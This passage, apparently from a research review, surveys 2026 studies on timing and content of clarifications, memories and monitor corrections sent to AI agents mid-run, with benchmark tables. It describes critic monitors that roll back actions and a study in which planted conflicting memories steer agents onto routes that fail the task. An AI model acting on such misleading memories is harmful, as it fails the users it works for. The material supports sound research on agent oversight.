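Suppose ten actions in a run depend on the output format, each contributes equally to V(0), and the agent can't undo any of them. If the agent takes three of them under the wrong assumption before the message arrives, the message can improve only the other seven, so it can provide at most 70% of V(0). It may provide less, because the agent also has to reconcile the new work with the old. Commitment here means completed actions, not a settled preference as in a single reasoning trace.

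The paper's definition of C(t), the share of actions taken so far that depend on the missing information, needs a correction. If an agent's first action depended on the goal, C would equal 1 and the bound would make any later message useless. The formula makes sense only if C is the share of all the information-dependent actions in the run that the agent has already taken.

Even then, the limit holds only under its assumptions. An agent that can overwrite a file or rerun a script can recover work that the formula counts as lost. In a pass/fail task, a single irreversible mistake can remove all the value long before C reaches 1. Gulati and colleagues predicted from this model that information about the goal would lose its value quickly, because nearly everything the agent does depends on it. They expected information about inputs to lose value more gradually, because fewer steps depend on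 it and an agent can often find the right source by exploring.

### What the clarification curves show

The table shows the share of model and task pairs in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that usually take 6 to 20 tool calls, and SWE-Bench Pro contains repairs to real software.

| Missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
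|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

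On MCP-Atlas, knowing the goal from the start raises performance from 0.40 to 0.80. A message that supplies the goal 10% of the way through the run still gives a gain of 0.38, or 95% of the full gain. The gain drops to 0.10 at 30% and 0.04 at 50%, and there is none from 70% onwards. One of the tasks asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", and without further guidance the models produced JSON instead of CSV. When the clarification came halfway through, two of the three models had already started to process the data as JSON and had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

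The results for inputs do not match the claim in the paper's summary that this information keeps its value until roughly the middle of the run. On MCP-Atlas, knowing the input from the start raises the score from 0.33 to 0.57, a gain of 0.24. A message supplying the input 10% of the way through the run gains 0.13, but one at 30% or 50% gains only 0.03, or about one extra success across 28 model and task pairs. At the 30% point, inputs therefore kept about an eighth of their value, compared with a quarter for goals. With a message at 90%, the score was 0.08 lower than with no message. The late message could have hurt performance, but the difference amounts to about two pairs.

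The researchers also claim in the summary that any kind of clarification after the midpoint does worse than none, but on SWE-Bench Pro, every late message in the table did better than none. A constraint supplied 90% of the way through still raised the score from 0.56 to 0.68, nearly half the gain from supplying it at the start. A goal supplied at 90% kept about two-thirds of its gain. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that "Earlier is always better" and that they found no sharp cutoff. This fits their data better than the summary does, although the small samples leave several of the curves uneven.

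Software repair may tolerate late information because an agent can edit a file again and rerun the tests. But the experiment's design is also part of the reason the results varied little with timing. Some of these repairs took a single action when the model had full instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same point and could not show any effect of timing. The messages may also have been more noticeable than the same words in a long prompt, which could explain why some early messages did better than complete instructions.

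The third benchmark, which simulates office work, was too hard to be very informative. The agents never succeeded on its missing-constraint tasks, even when they were given the constraint at the start. Gulati and colleagues do describe one way a late constraint can backfire there. When an agent learned halfway through a budget report that the figures should be in thousands, it went back to rescale them, and such changes sometimes introduced rounding errors.

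The researchers argue that the best timing depends mostly on the task, because different models' scores ranked the tasks and conditions in a similar order. On the office tasks, the rank correlations between models were 0.78 to 0.87. But models would agree on which tasks are easy even if timing had no effect, so these correlations are weak evidence about timing.

An overseer can't rely on the agent to ask in time either. In another 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions and warned them that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently, but these three would usually have missed the period in which learning the goal helped most on MCP-Atlas.

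### Telling an agent to change its strategy

A new instruction can also concern how the agent approaches the task. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied agents that spend up to ten hours training a small language model to score better on a test. Each agent has to choose a training strategy, such as reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Across 1,338 runs, the agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions between training attempts. Otherwise, they adjusted the approach they had started with.

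Advice at the beginning changed the agent's strategy but did not make the agent more willing to revise it. In runs on competition maths, a human reviewer rejected the agent's plan for supervised fine-tuning and told it to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning. The agent complied, and even skipped a short warm-up that the reviewer had allowed. Its scores peaked within the first few training attempts and mostly fell to zero after that. It kept tuning the new strategy without going back to its best version or reconsidering the approach.

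Lim and colleagues tested mid-run advice by returning to a saved point in one completed run on each of three tests. They told the agent either to reconsider its strategy or to switch to a particular alternative, and gave it as much time as had remained at that point in the original run. All three original runs had used supervised fine-tuning, and the alternatives all involved reinforcement learning.

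| Message at the saved point | Primary-school maths | Programming | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original run) | 47.76% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Reconsider the current strategy | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Switch to a named strategy | 65.20% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

Naming an alternative raised the score by 17.44 percentage points on primary-school maths and by 10.8 on programming. On competition maths it gained two problems, which is too few to mean much. After the bare request, the agent chose supervised fine-tuning again every time and kept changing its data and settings. Its programming score was 20 points lower than in the original run. Some of that gap could be chance, because scores on that test vary widely between runs, but the request clearly did not help. Vague prompts to think again had similarly little effect in single reasoning traces.

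Naming an alternative is not always enough, however. In other runs, the main agent could consult a second agent that evaluated its trained models. The main agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution, such as changes to settings or data formats, but none of its 21 suggestions to change strategy, many of which named reinforcement learning. In one run, the main agent wrote the code for reinforcement learning but never ran it. The authority of the message may have mattered as much as its content, since the human gave an instruction and the evaluator only made suggestions.

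These experiments do not show when such an instruction works best, because the researchers ran each test only once and did not try the same instruction at several points. They also chose the saved points and the alternative strategies after seeing how the runs had ended, which a live overseer could not do. They used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models gave more erratic results or had trained on the test questions, so the newest agents may respond differently.

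They do suggest why a change of strategy partway through can still work. The earlier fine-tuning had already taught the small models to give answers in the required format, so reinforcement learning could build on that work without having to undo it. The agent also had enough time. On competition maths, almost five of the ten hours remained, and the new training took about three and a half.

### Advice from earlier tasks

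Many agents store notes from earlier tasks, called memories, and retrieve them for new ones. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) tested agents that saw a memory only at the first step (early), at every step (persistent), or not until the third step (late). Helpful memories gave sound advice, such as opening a product's page before writing a review. Conflicting memories referred to real buttons and pages but recommended a route that did not complete the task.

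On 77 tasks from WebArena, a set of web tasks with a median length of about seven steps, late memories had a weak effect. The researchers concluded that the agents had already committed to a course of action. They then built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 tasks with a median of 15 steps, where late helpful memories did almost as well as persistent ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

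| Model | No memory | Late helpful memory | Persistent helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | 33.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 |

The third step, which counts as "late" in both sets, comes about 43% of the way through a typical WebArena task but only 20% of the way through a typical MemTrapBench task. If the late memory then stayed visible, as the description implies, the agents had it for most of the longer MemTrapBench tasks. The result is therefore better evidence that agents can do without advice for the first two steps than that they can use advice near the end.

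The content of the memories also matters. Some tasks in MemTrapBench need a value that the helpful memory contains, and persistent memories raised success on those by 58 to 74 percentage points. An agent loses nothing by learning such a value at the third step if it doesn't need it until the tenth. On WebArena, Chen and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how well an agent could match a memory's advice to items on the current page. The average rose from about 0.1 at the start to between 0.35 and 0.54 when the late memory arrived. So a short wait can make advice easier to apply, because the agent has reached a page that the advice is about.

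Bad advice took effect more easily. When a conflicting memory was visible throughout, the five models followed it at the first step in 63% to 72% of WebArena tasks. Success rates usually fell more for the more capable models, because they would have succeeded more often without the memory. For Qwen3.5-27B, a persistent conflicting memory lowered success by 20.8 percentage points, significantly more than one that appeared only at the first step.

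Delay also seemed to reduce the benefit of good advice more than the harm of bad advice. On WebArena, conflicting memories given late to both Qwen models had about two-thirds of the effect they had when given early, while helpful memories given late had almost no effect. These ratios are unreliable because they compare small differences. Gemma-4-26B also benefited more from late helpful memories than from early ones.

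Chen and colleagues also moved the memories from the system prompt to the bottom of each observation. The harm from conflicting memories on MemTrapBench changed by no more than half a percentage point, but the benefit of helpful ones shrank, falling from 30.7 points to 14.7 for Qwen3.5-27B. Adding a warning to verify the memory before acting reduced the harm from conflicting memories by 17.2 points in that model, but also reduced the benefit of helpful ones by 11 points. A general call for caution may therefore bring back some of the self-doubt that the vouching sentence removed.

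### Why some content loses value with delay

Goals, which tell the agent what to produce, lost value fastest when the agent finished quickly and did not return to its work, as on MCP-Atlas. Inputs on that benchmark lost value at least as quickly, because an agent that starts from the wrong data builds its later steps on them. Goals, constraints and inputs all stayed useful much longer in software repair, plausibly because the agent can revise finished work. The type of information alone can't explain the decline.

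Advice about a later step stays useful until the agent reaches that step. A new strategy can stay useful for hours if the earlier work supports it and enough time remains. A fact that changes a premise loses value faster, because the agent may have to redo everything it has derived from the old premise.

In the reasoning experiments, however, part of the apparent decline came from models rejecting the update. An overseer can address this by making clear that the update comes from the user and saying exactly what should change. A more convincing message won't help if the agent has already finished the affected work, unless the agent can also revise that work or start again.

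Starting the task again can be the better choice. Chen and colleagues let Qwen3.5-27B attempt the WebArena tasks without a memory, then gave it a second attempt with a helpful memory whenever it failed. It completed 50.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 41.6% when it had the memory from the start but only one attempt. On MemTrapBench, a second attempt without the memory added only two to three percentage points, so most of the benefit there came from the memory. This approach requires a way to recognise failure and an environment that the overseer can reset.

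None of these studies held the information and its timing constant while varying whether the agent could undo its work. A researcher could test this by giving the same late correction to agents that can overwrite their output and to agents that must submit each part as they finish it. If reversibility explains the difference between the benchmarks, the correction should keep most of its value for the first group and lose most of it for the second. The developer's rule about invoice dates would then be easy to apply while the agent is still editing `tax.py`, but much harder once the agent has emailed the invoices to customers.

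## Corrections sent by a monitor during an agent's run

A developer can't watch every step of every run, so she may have a second model monitor them. This monitor, often called a critic, reads the trajectory as it grows and predicts whether the run will fail. When the predicted probability of failure is high enough, the harness either adds a warning to the agent's context or rolls back the last action and has the agent try again. In the invoice task, a monitor might flag the edit to `tax_old.py` so that the harness can undo it before the agent builds on it.

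A monitor can also do harm by interrupting runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this harm in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled with the run's final outcome. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that when a failing example was paired with a successful one, the critic gave the failing one a higher probability of failure in 94% of pairs. Even so, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38% when this critic was switched on.

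When the critic estimated the probability of failure at above 0.6, the harness either undid the agent's latest action or let it stand and added the warning "this action may lead to task failure. Please reconsider your approach." The agent had 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene up to three times.

### The break-even failure rate

Vasudev and colleagues compared the outcome of each task with and without the critic. Their formula uses three rates:

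- **p**, the failure rate, is the share of tasks that the agent fails unaided.
- **r**, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic.
- **d**, the disruption rate, is the share of unaided successes that become failures with the critic.

The critic therefore gains p × r of all tasks and loses (1 − p) × d:

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The two terms are equal when p × (r + d) = d, so the break-even failure rate is

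p* = d / (r + d)

The critic helps on average only if the agent fails more often than this.

In a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, an agent running Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The recovery rate was 0.12 and the disruption rate 0.56, which gives a break-even failure rate of 0.56 / 0.68 = 0.82. The expected change in the success rate is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The critic turned more than half of the agent's successes into failures, but the agent had so few successes that the tasks the critic recovered outnumbered the ones it disrupted.

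If p were 0.43 and the other two rates stayed the same, the change would be 0.43 × 0.12 − 0.57 × 0.56 = −0.27, a loss of about 27 points. The same agent fails 43% of the time on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, but it lost only four points in one set of 100 questions. The critic disrupted 11 of its 58 successes and recovered 7 of its 42 failures. The disruption rate was 0.19 instead of 0.56, so an overseer can't assume that rates measured on one kind of task will hold on another.

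Chance also affects the estimates. An agent that attempts the same tasks twice will fail some it solved the first time and solve some it failed, and these changes count as disruptions and recoveries in the formula. If an intervention had no effect, the formula would give a break-even equal to the pilot's failure rate. The pilot's break-even of 0.82 is close to its failure rate of 0.89, so chance may account for much of both r and d.

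### Where the generic warning did harm

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in the full experiments, averaged over repeated runs. GAIA is a set of tasks for a general assistant that can search the web and use tools.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Unaided | With rollback | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
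| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

The GAIA sample had only 30 tasks, too few to reliably detect differences below about 12 points, so only the MiniMax losses on GAIA are clear. Warnings improved Qwen-3-8B's performance on ALFWorld by 2.8 points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.014) but close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

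Whenever the critic turned a success into a failure, the unaided agent had reached the right answer at step 0 or 1. One question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent immediately had the answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened, the agent began a search, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, which accounts for much of MiniMax's collapse in performance.

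The critic also intervened far too often for a supposedly accurate predictor. It used all three of its interventions on 78 of the 100 questions, although the agent would have failed only 42 unaided. At least 36 of the 58 questions the agent would have answered correctly on its own therefore received all three. A critic can have a high AUROC and still have a badly placed threshold, because AUROC only measures how well it ranks cases. But none of the six thresholds tested between 0.4 and 0.9 brought success back to the unaided level.

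Vasudev and colleagues also compared the critic with simpler timing rules, using rollback with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA.

| When the harness intervened | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0 |
| When the critic's probability passed 0.6 | 51.0 |
| When the critic's probability passed 0.7 | 54.0 |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0 |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0 |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3 |
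| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7 |

The critic did only two points better than random timing at the same rate. That gap means little, because the same critic with the same threshold scored 54.7% in the main experiment. The larger drop at 50% does suggest that more interruptions do more damage. Random insertion inside a reasoning trace often helped, but there the inserted text could raise a relevant consideration.

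On HotPotQA, intervening only after step 5 avoided disrupting runs that quickly reached correct answers. On ALFWorld, the same rule removed the gain from intervening, leaving success at 5.8% with warnings and 4.3% with rollback. Waiting helps when an agent usually succeeds early, but it misses chances to rescue an agent that usually fails.

Changing the warning text had mixed effects. Removing it slightly raised Qwen-3-8B's score in the warning condition, from 49.7% to 52.0%, and slightly lowered GLM-4.7's, from 71.0% to 68.7%. These results are hard to interpret because a warning without text should leave the run unchanged, yet Qwen-3-8B still scored five points below its unaided level. Replacing the fixed warning with one written for the situation by the agent's own model raised Qwen-3-8B's score from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The published template for this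 version contains an instruction to stop, the predicted probability of failure and a request for a different approach, but no facts about the task that the agent lacks.

### What perfect prediction could add

A perfect critic would intervene only in runs that were going to fail. This removes the disruption term and leaves a gain of p × r. Vasudev and colleagues selected those runs after the fact and estimated the maximum gain on HotPotQA at 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax.

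The paper concludes that accurate prediction matters less than how the agent responds to correction. That is reasonable for the possible gain, but it understates how much harm more accurate prediction could prevent. MiniMax would score 68% with a perfect critic, compared with about 38% with the real one.

The paper's figures for individual models also need caution. For GLM-4.7, the pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA show 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a large net gain, but the model's success rate never rose on either benchmark. For MiniMax, the paper reports 7.3 disruptions per recovery, but its own counts are nearly equal, at 62 and 61. The success rates in the main results are safer evidence than these estimates of r and d.

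Letting the agent finish twice and keeping the better run had a higher maximum gain, 6.7 to 11 points, but reaching it requires a perfect judge. In a small test, the critic picked the better run in only 25% to 64% of the cases where the outcomes differed.

If prediction is already perfect, the only way to gain more on the same tasks is to raise r by giving the agent a correction it can use.

### Guidance drawn from earlier mistakes

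*ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still got sizeable gains with a much weaker predictor, the average entropy of the tokens in the agent's latest step. Entropy separated correct from incorrect steps with an AUROC of only 0.62 during the search and 0.72 at the final answer. The harness always intervenes when entropy is above an upper threshold and never when it is below a lower one. Between the two, the probability of intervening rises with entropy. Kim and colleagues instead inserted their safety reminders when entropy was low.

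The guidance came from a collection of past errors. The researchers paired successful and failed runs on 170 training questions and recorded what the agent did wrong, why, and how to avoid it. During a new run, a 235-billion-parameter model selected relevant entries and adapted them to the agent's situation. The harness added the result to the latest tool output or, if the agent had proposed a final answer, sent it to the agent so that it could continue. After each intervention, the harness added no guidance for one step so that the agent could act on what it had received.

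One question was how many Universal films had earned over a billion dollars since 2020. Unaided, the agent wrongly counted a *Spider-Man* film distributed by Sony. It reached the right count after it was guided to look for lists that name each film's distributor and to check every film against both conditions.

Across four sets of web questions, average accuracy rose from 32.2% to 41.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 45.3% for Qwen3-32B. The researchers also varied the trigger and source of the guidance for Qwen3-8B on GAIA and xbench.

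| Trigger and guidance | GAIA (%) | xbench (%) | Average steps on GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Every other step, adapted guidance | 38.8 | 36.4 | 9.5 |
| A Claude model decides, adapted guidance | 39.5 | 36.6 | 8.6 |
| High entropy, adapted guidance | 36.9 | 37.2 | 5.8 |
| High entropy, closest past entry unadapted | 30.9 | 27.8 | 5.5 |

The three triggers gave similar accuracy, and the entropy trigger mainly reduced the number of steps. With the same trigger, replacing the adapted guidance with an unadapted entry removed most of the gain, so the content of the guidance mattered much more than the choice of trigger. Some of the benefit may come from the larger model's ability, but a 4-billion-parameter model also improved the 32-billion-parameter agent, by 5.2 points on one benchmark and 9.7 on the other.

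### Warnings about a specific pitfall

*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's next action. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, proposes an action, the world model comments on it, and the agent keeps or revises the action before executing it. The harness then drops the comment from the context so it can't influence later decisions.

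In a pilot study, the world model commented on every step. The researchers sampled 400 comments that changed the agent's action and 400 that did not. Of the comments that changed the action, 76.8% predicted failure or lack of progress, compared with 29.0% of those that did not. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the agent's success rate was 65.2% when it received only the comments that predicted a pitfall, 66.7% when it received every comment, and 54.6% when it received none. On WebArena-Lite, a subset of the WebArena tasks, the filtered comments brought almost no gain (72.9% against 72.7%).

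Guidance can change an agent's actions without improving them. On WebArena-Lite, predictions of the whole remaining run changed the agent's actions most often but lowered its success rate to 71.1%. Predictions that stopped at the next subgoal raised it to 74.1%.

The researchers then trained the world model to warn the agent only when it predicted a pitfall, and rewarded it when the agent succeeded. Success reached 78.9% on ScienceWorld and 80.4% on WebArena-Lite. The unaided agent failed 27.3% of the WebArena-Lite tasks, so the warnings must have recovered at least 28% of those failures (7.7 / 27.3), and more if they caused any new ones. The perfect-critic results of Vasudev and colleagues imply recovery rates of only 11% to 18%.

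Knowledge of the environment explains much of the ScienceWorld gain. Showing the agent a successful run of a similar task at the start raised success to 70.2%, while the pitfall warnings raised it to 71.4% before the reward-based training, which brought most of the remaining gain. When the researchers gave the other methods the same training on ScienceWorld, the pitfall warnings still did best, so sending guidance at the relevant step probably also helps.

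*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares generic and specific feedback on an agent's tool calls. Specific feedback raised task success to 22.1% and cut the rate of false blocks, where the monitor stops a correct action, by more than two-thirds to 2.9%. On unfamiliar tasks, success stayed near 2% with every method.

### Rules, regular checks and blocked actions

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system that separates deciding when to intervene from writing the advice. It uses fixed rules to detect ten patterns, such as repeating an action, spending seven steps in one phase of the work or submitting a fix without testing it. When a rule fires, a stronger model recommends a next step. The harness calls this model at most once every five steps and sends prewritten advice in between. For the more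 serious patterns, it also blocks the agent's proposed action.

The counts below are totals for three agents on the software repairs in SWE-bench Pro.

| Method | Successes lost | Failures recovered | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and advisor (LivePlan) | 11 | 92 | 81 |
| Advisor every five steps, no rules | 44 | 99 | 55 |
| Rules with prewritten advice only | 44 | 68 | 24 |

Replacing the regular checks with rules cut the losses by three-quarters and kept nearly all the recoveries. The rules alone did not protect successful runs, since prewritten advice lost as many successes as the regular checks did. Liu and colleagues found that in the runs LivePlan spoiled, the advice was usually right but the agent failed to carry it out.

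In all 244 runs that LivePlan recovered across two benchmarks, it first intervened in the first third of the run, so early intervention is not harmful in itself. But this doesn't show that early intervention caused the recoveries, because the count leaves out how early LivePlan intervened in the runs that it failed to recover.

*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined how often a monitor should check a coding agent. Without help, an agent running GPT-5-mini solved 145 of 300 software repair tasks. With advice every three steps, it solved 23.9% of the other 155, compared with 14.2% with advice every 15 steps. It still solved at least 88% of the original 145 at every interval tested. Assuming the 88% figure, checking every three steps increases the total number of tasks solved if the agent's unaided failure rate is above about 0.33, and this agent's rate was 0.52.

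Their own monitor first checks the run after five steps. If the run looks healthy, the monitor gives advice and waits two steps longer before the next check, up to 20 steps. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the harness discards the proposed action, has the agent try again with the guidance, and returns to checking every five steps. This raised the success rate of an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.0% to 42.3%.

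Most of the improvement over ordinary advice came from the option to discard actions. The success rate was 35.0% when the monitor could only advise. When it could also discard actions, checking every five steps matched the adaptive schedule's 42.0% success rate but needed about eight checks per task instead of six.

LivePlan reached 26.7% on the same repairs, while plain advice every five steps reached 34.0%, the reverse of the order that Liu and colleagues found. This agent did everything through shell commands, which may have been harder for the rules to classify. With another agent that used clearly defined tools, LivePlan reached 35.3% and advice every five steps reached 30.7%. How well a trigger works may therefore depend on the harness.

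### Checking whether the agent acted on earlier guidance

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out which decision caused an agent's run to fail and puts corrective guidance at the start of the agent's next attempt. The guidance describes the kind of action to change without giving the exact answer.

Agents often departed from this guidance as the new attempt went on. Of 173 retries, 99% followed all of it immediately after receiving it, 71% were still doing so by the fifth tool call, and fewer than half by the thirteenth. These figures don't directly measure whether the guidance's influence faded. A run that broke one instruction counted as non-adherent from then on, so the share could only fall, even if that influence stayed constant. The rate of new departures actually decreased, from about 8% of the still-adherent runs at each step up to the fifth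 to about 4% at each step after that.

The full version of AgentTether therefore checks during the retry whether the agent has carried out the expected corrections. It also looks for repeated calls and departures from the task. When it finds a problem, the harness usually adds a correction to the latest tool result. It leaves a gap between corrections and sends at most three reminders about forgotten guidance per run. It stops intervening once the agent has made all the expected corrections, unless the agent starts repeating itself.

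The researchers tested the system on 123 customer-service tasks that an agent running Qwen3.7-max had failed. Given up to three retries, the agent solved 43.1% of them without guidance, 60.2% with guidance at the start of each retry, and 69.1% when it also received corrections during the run. With the corrections added, the agent solved 16 tasks that it had failed with starting guidance alone, but it failed five that it had solved that way. The gain was statistically significant only in banking, the domain with the longest tasks.

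AgentTether was tested only on tasks that had already failed without it, so it could not disrupt a run that would otherwise have succeeded. In the formula, p is 1 and the disruption term is zero. The results therefore provide little evidence of how it would affect runs that were going well. Limiting it to failed runs also requires a reliable way to detect failure.

### Why these designs help where generic warnings harm

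| Design | Success without and with help | Content of the guidance | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudev and colleagues, warning on HotPotQA | 57–70% to 35–67% | Failure is likely, so reconsider | Critic's probability above 0.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32–38% to 42–45% | Past errors adapted to the current step | High entropy |
| Wang, Ding and colleagues | 55–73% to 79–80% | A specific pitfall and how to avoid it | A predicted pitfall |
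| Liu and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | 13–53% to 28–58% | A recommended next step | A rule fires |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | 17% to 42% | Advice on recent steps | A check every 5 to 20 steps |
| Zhao and colleagues, failed tasks only | 43% to 69% | Corrections from a diagnosed failure | Guidance not followed, or repeated calls |

Low starting success explains some of the gains, since an agent that often fails has fewer successes to lose, but it can't explain all of them. When Vasudev and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on GAIA, the agent failed 81% of the time without interventions, and interventions lowered its success. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on GAIA, it failed 71% of the time without guidance, and guidance raised its success by almost eight points. If r and d were the same in both studies, the formula would predict the opposite. The harnesses differed and the first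 study's sample was small, but the guidance also differed greatly.

The most direct evidence that content matters comes from comparisons that kept the trigger the same. Adapted guidance beat unadapted entries in ExpSeek, and an advisor's recommendations beat prewritten advice in LivePlan. An agent with a correct answer learns from a generic warning only that something may be wrong, so its natural response is to abandon the answer. A specific warning gives the agent something to check, and it can carry on if it finds no problem.

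Specific guidance can still mislead the agent. Many of these monitors used a stronger model than the agent or drew on knowledge of the environment, so they may have done part of the agent's work. Corrections will probably help less when the monitor has neither advantage.

The trigger matters most when the guidance is likely to disrupt a good run. In ExpSeek, extra interventions mainly added time, while in LivePlan, regular checks spoiled four times as many successes as the rules did. Checking an action before it runs also helps, because the agent can drop a bad step without repairing its effects.

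There is less evidence on the minimum gap between interventions. Zhang and colleagues varied the gap from zero to two steps, along with the entropy threshold, and found that accuracy levelled off but did not fall as interventions became more frequent. In the banking tasks, Zhao and colleagues counted an average of 11.3 interventions per run in the 13 runs that AgentTether rescued and 29.3 in the three that it spoiled. In the spoiled runs, repeated warnings around a required action seem to have made the agent keep replanning instead of carrying it out. But a run that is already going badly also triggers more warnings, and three cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

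## How long guidance lasts in long sessions, and what repetition does

Developers often put standing instructions in a file that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) measured how well Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept following one such instruction when nobody repeated it. The file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The agent never added this comment without the instruction, so a program could check each function for compliance.

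In the main set of 1,150 sessions, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, odds of 3 to 1 (75%) would fall to about 1.7 to 1 (63%) after ten more functions (3 × 0.944^10). Much of the decline occurred in the first three or four functions. One of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline, while in another the odds fell by 17% per function. McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it only during the analysis, so it needs replication.

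Distance from the instruction may not be the cause. McMillan found no detectable difference between instruction files of 25 and 500 lines, or between placing the instruction at the top and the bottom of a 250-line file. But a few hundred lines is little compared with the code and tool output of a whole session. The agent's own code could also be a cause, because once it has written a function without the comment, every later prompt contains an example of leaving the comment out.

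### One anchor over a hundred messages

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, inserted text into recordings of 57 real sessions with Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied a session up to a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the register of a standard assistant, which disclaims personal preferences. Drift is the difference between this score and the score after meaningless filler of the same length.

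The drift usually appeared early and then stopped growing. Across all the sessions, it was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly after that. In one long session, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no drift at steps 1 and 5 but had lost 0.68 points by step 25. The average drift ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 points, depending on which of five judge models scored it.

The researchers then tested whether inserted text could restore Claude Sonnet 5's register, and for how long. In the first condition, the inserted text is an anchor of four short messages. The user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and the model acknowledges this. The user then asks for single-line commands without explanation and gives an example, which the model answers in that form. In the second condition, the user repeats the session's original goal word for word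 and asks the model to keep working towards it. The control has no inserted text.

They measured the effect at lags of 0 to 100 messages, filling the gap with text from the recorded session. The anchor kept the score near the maximum at every lag, while the effect of the repeated goal faded towards the control. However, the anchor tells the model how to answer questions about its preferences, while the goal is unrelated to them. A reminder of the goal might last much longer if the test measured whether the agent kept working on the right task.

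Claude Sonnet 4.5 also followed the anchor as a new instruction, rather than just returning to its earlier behaviour. Its average score was 1.47 after filler, but 3.00 with the anchor.

To test whether any structured exchange would help, the researchers replaced the anchor's content with unrelated requests. The table shows average scores for ten sessions, combining short and long lags.

| Inserted text | Score (0–3) |
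|---|---|
| Anchor's instruction twice, without the example | 2.99 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Request for numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Request for unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Request for note headings | 1.90 |
| None | 1.54 |

The unrelated requests raised the score by 0.36 to 0.62 points, so part of the anchor's effect comes from any short, disciplined exchange, and the rest depends on the anchor's content. Scores with the anchor were 0.83 points higher than with the unit conversions immediately after the insertion and 0.99 points higher at the longer lag, which suggests that the effect of having an exchange fades while the effect of the anchor's content lasts.

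Stating the instruction twice restored the register as well as the anchor did, but this is not evidence that repetition helps, because the identity reminder alone reached about 3.0 in a separate test when given only once. The second copy also always came directly before the question, so the result does not show how long the instruction's effect lasts.

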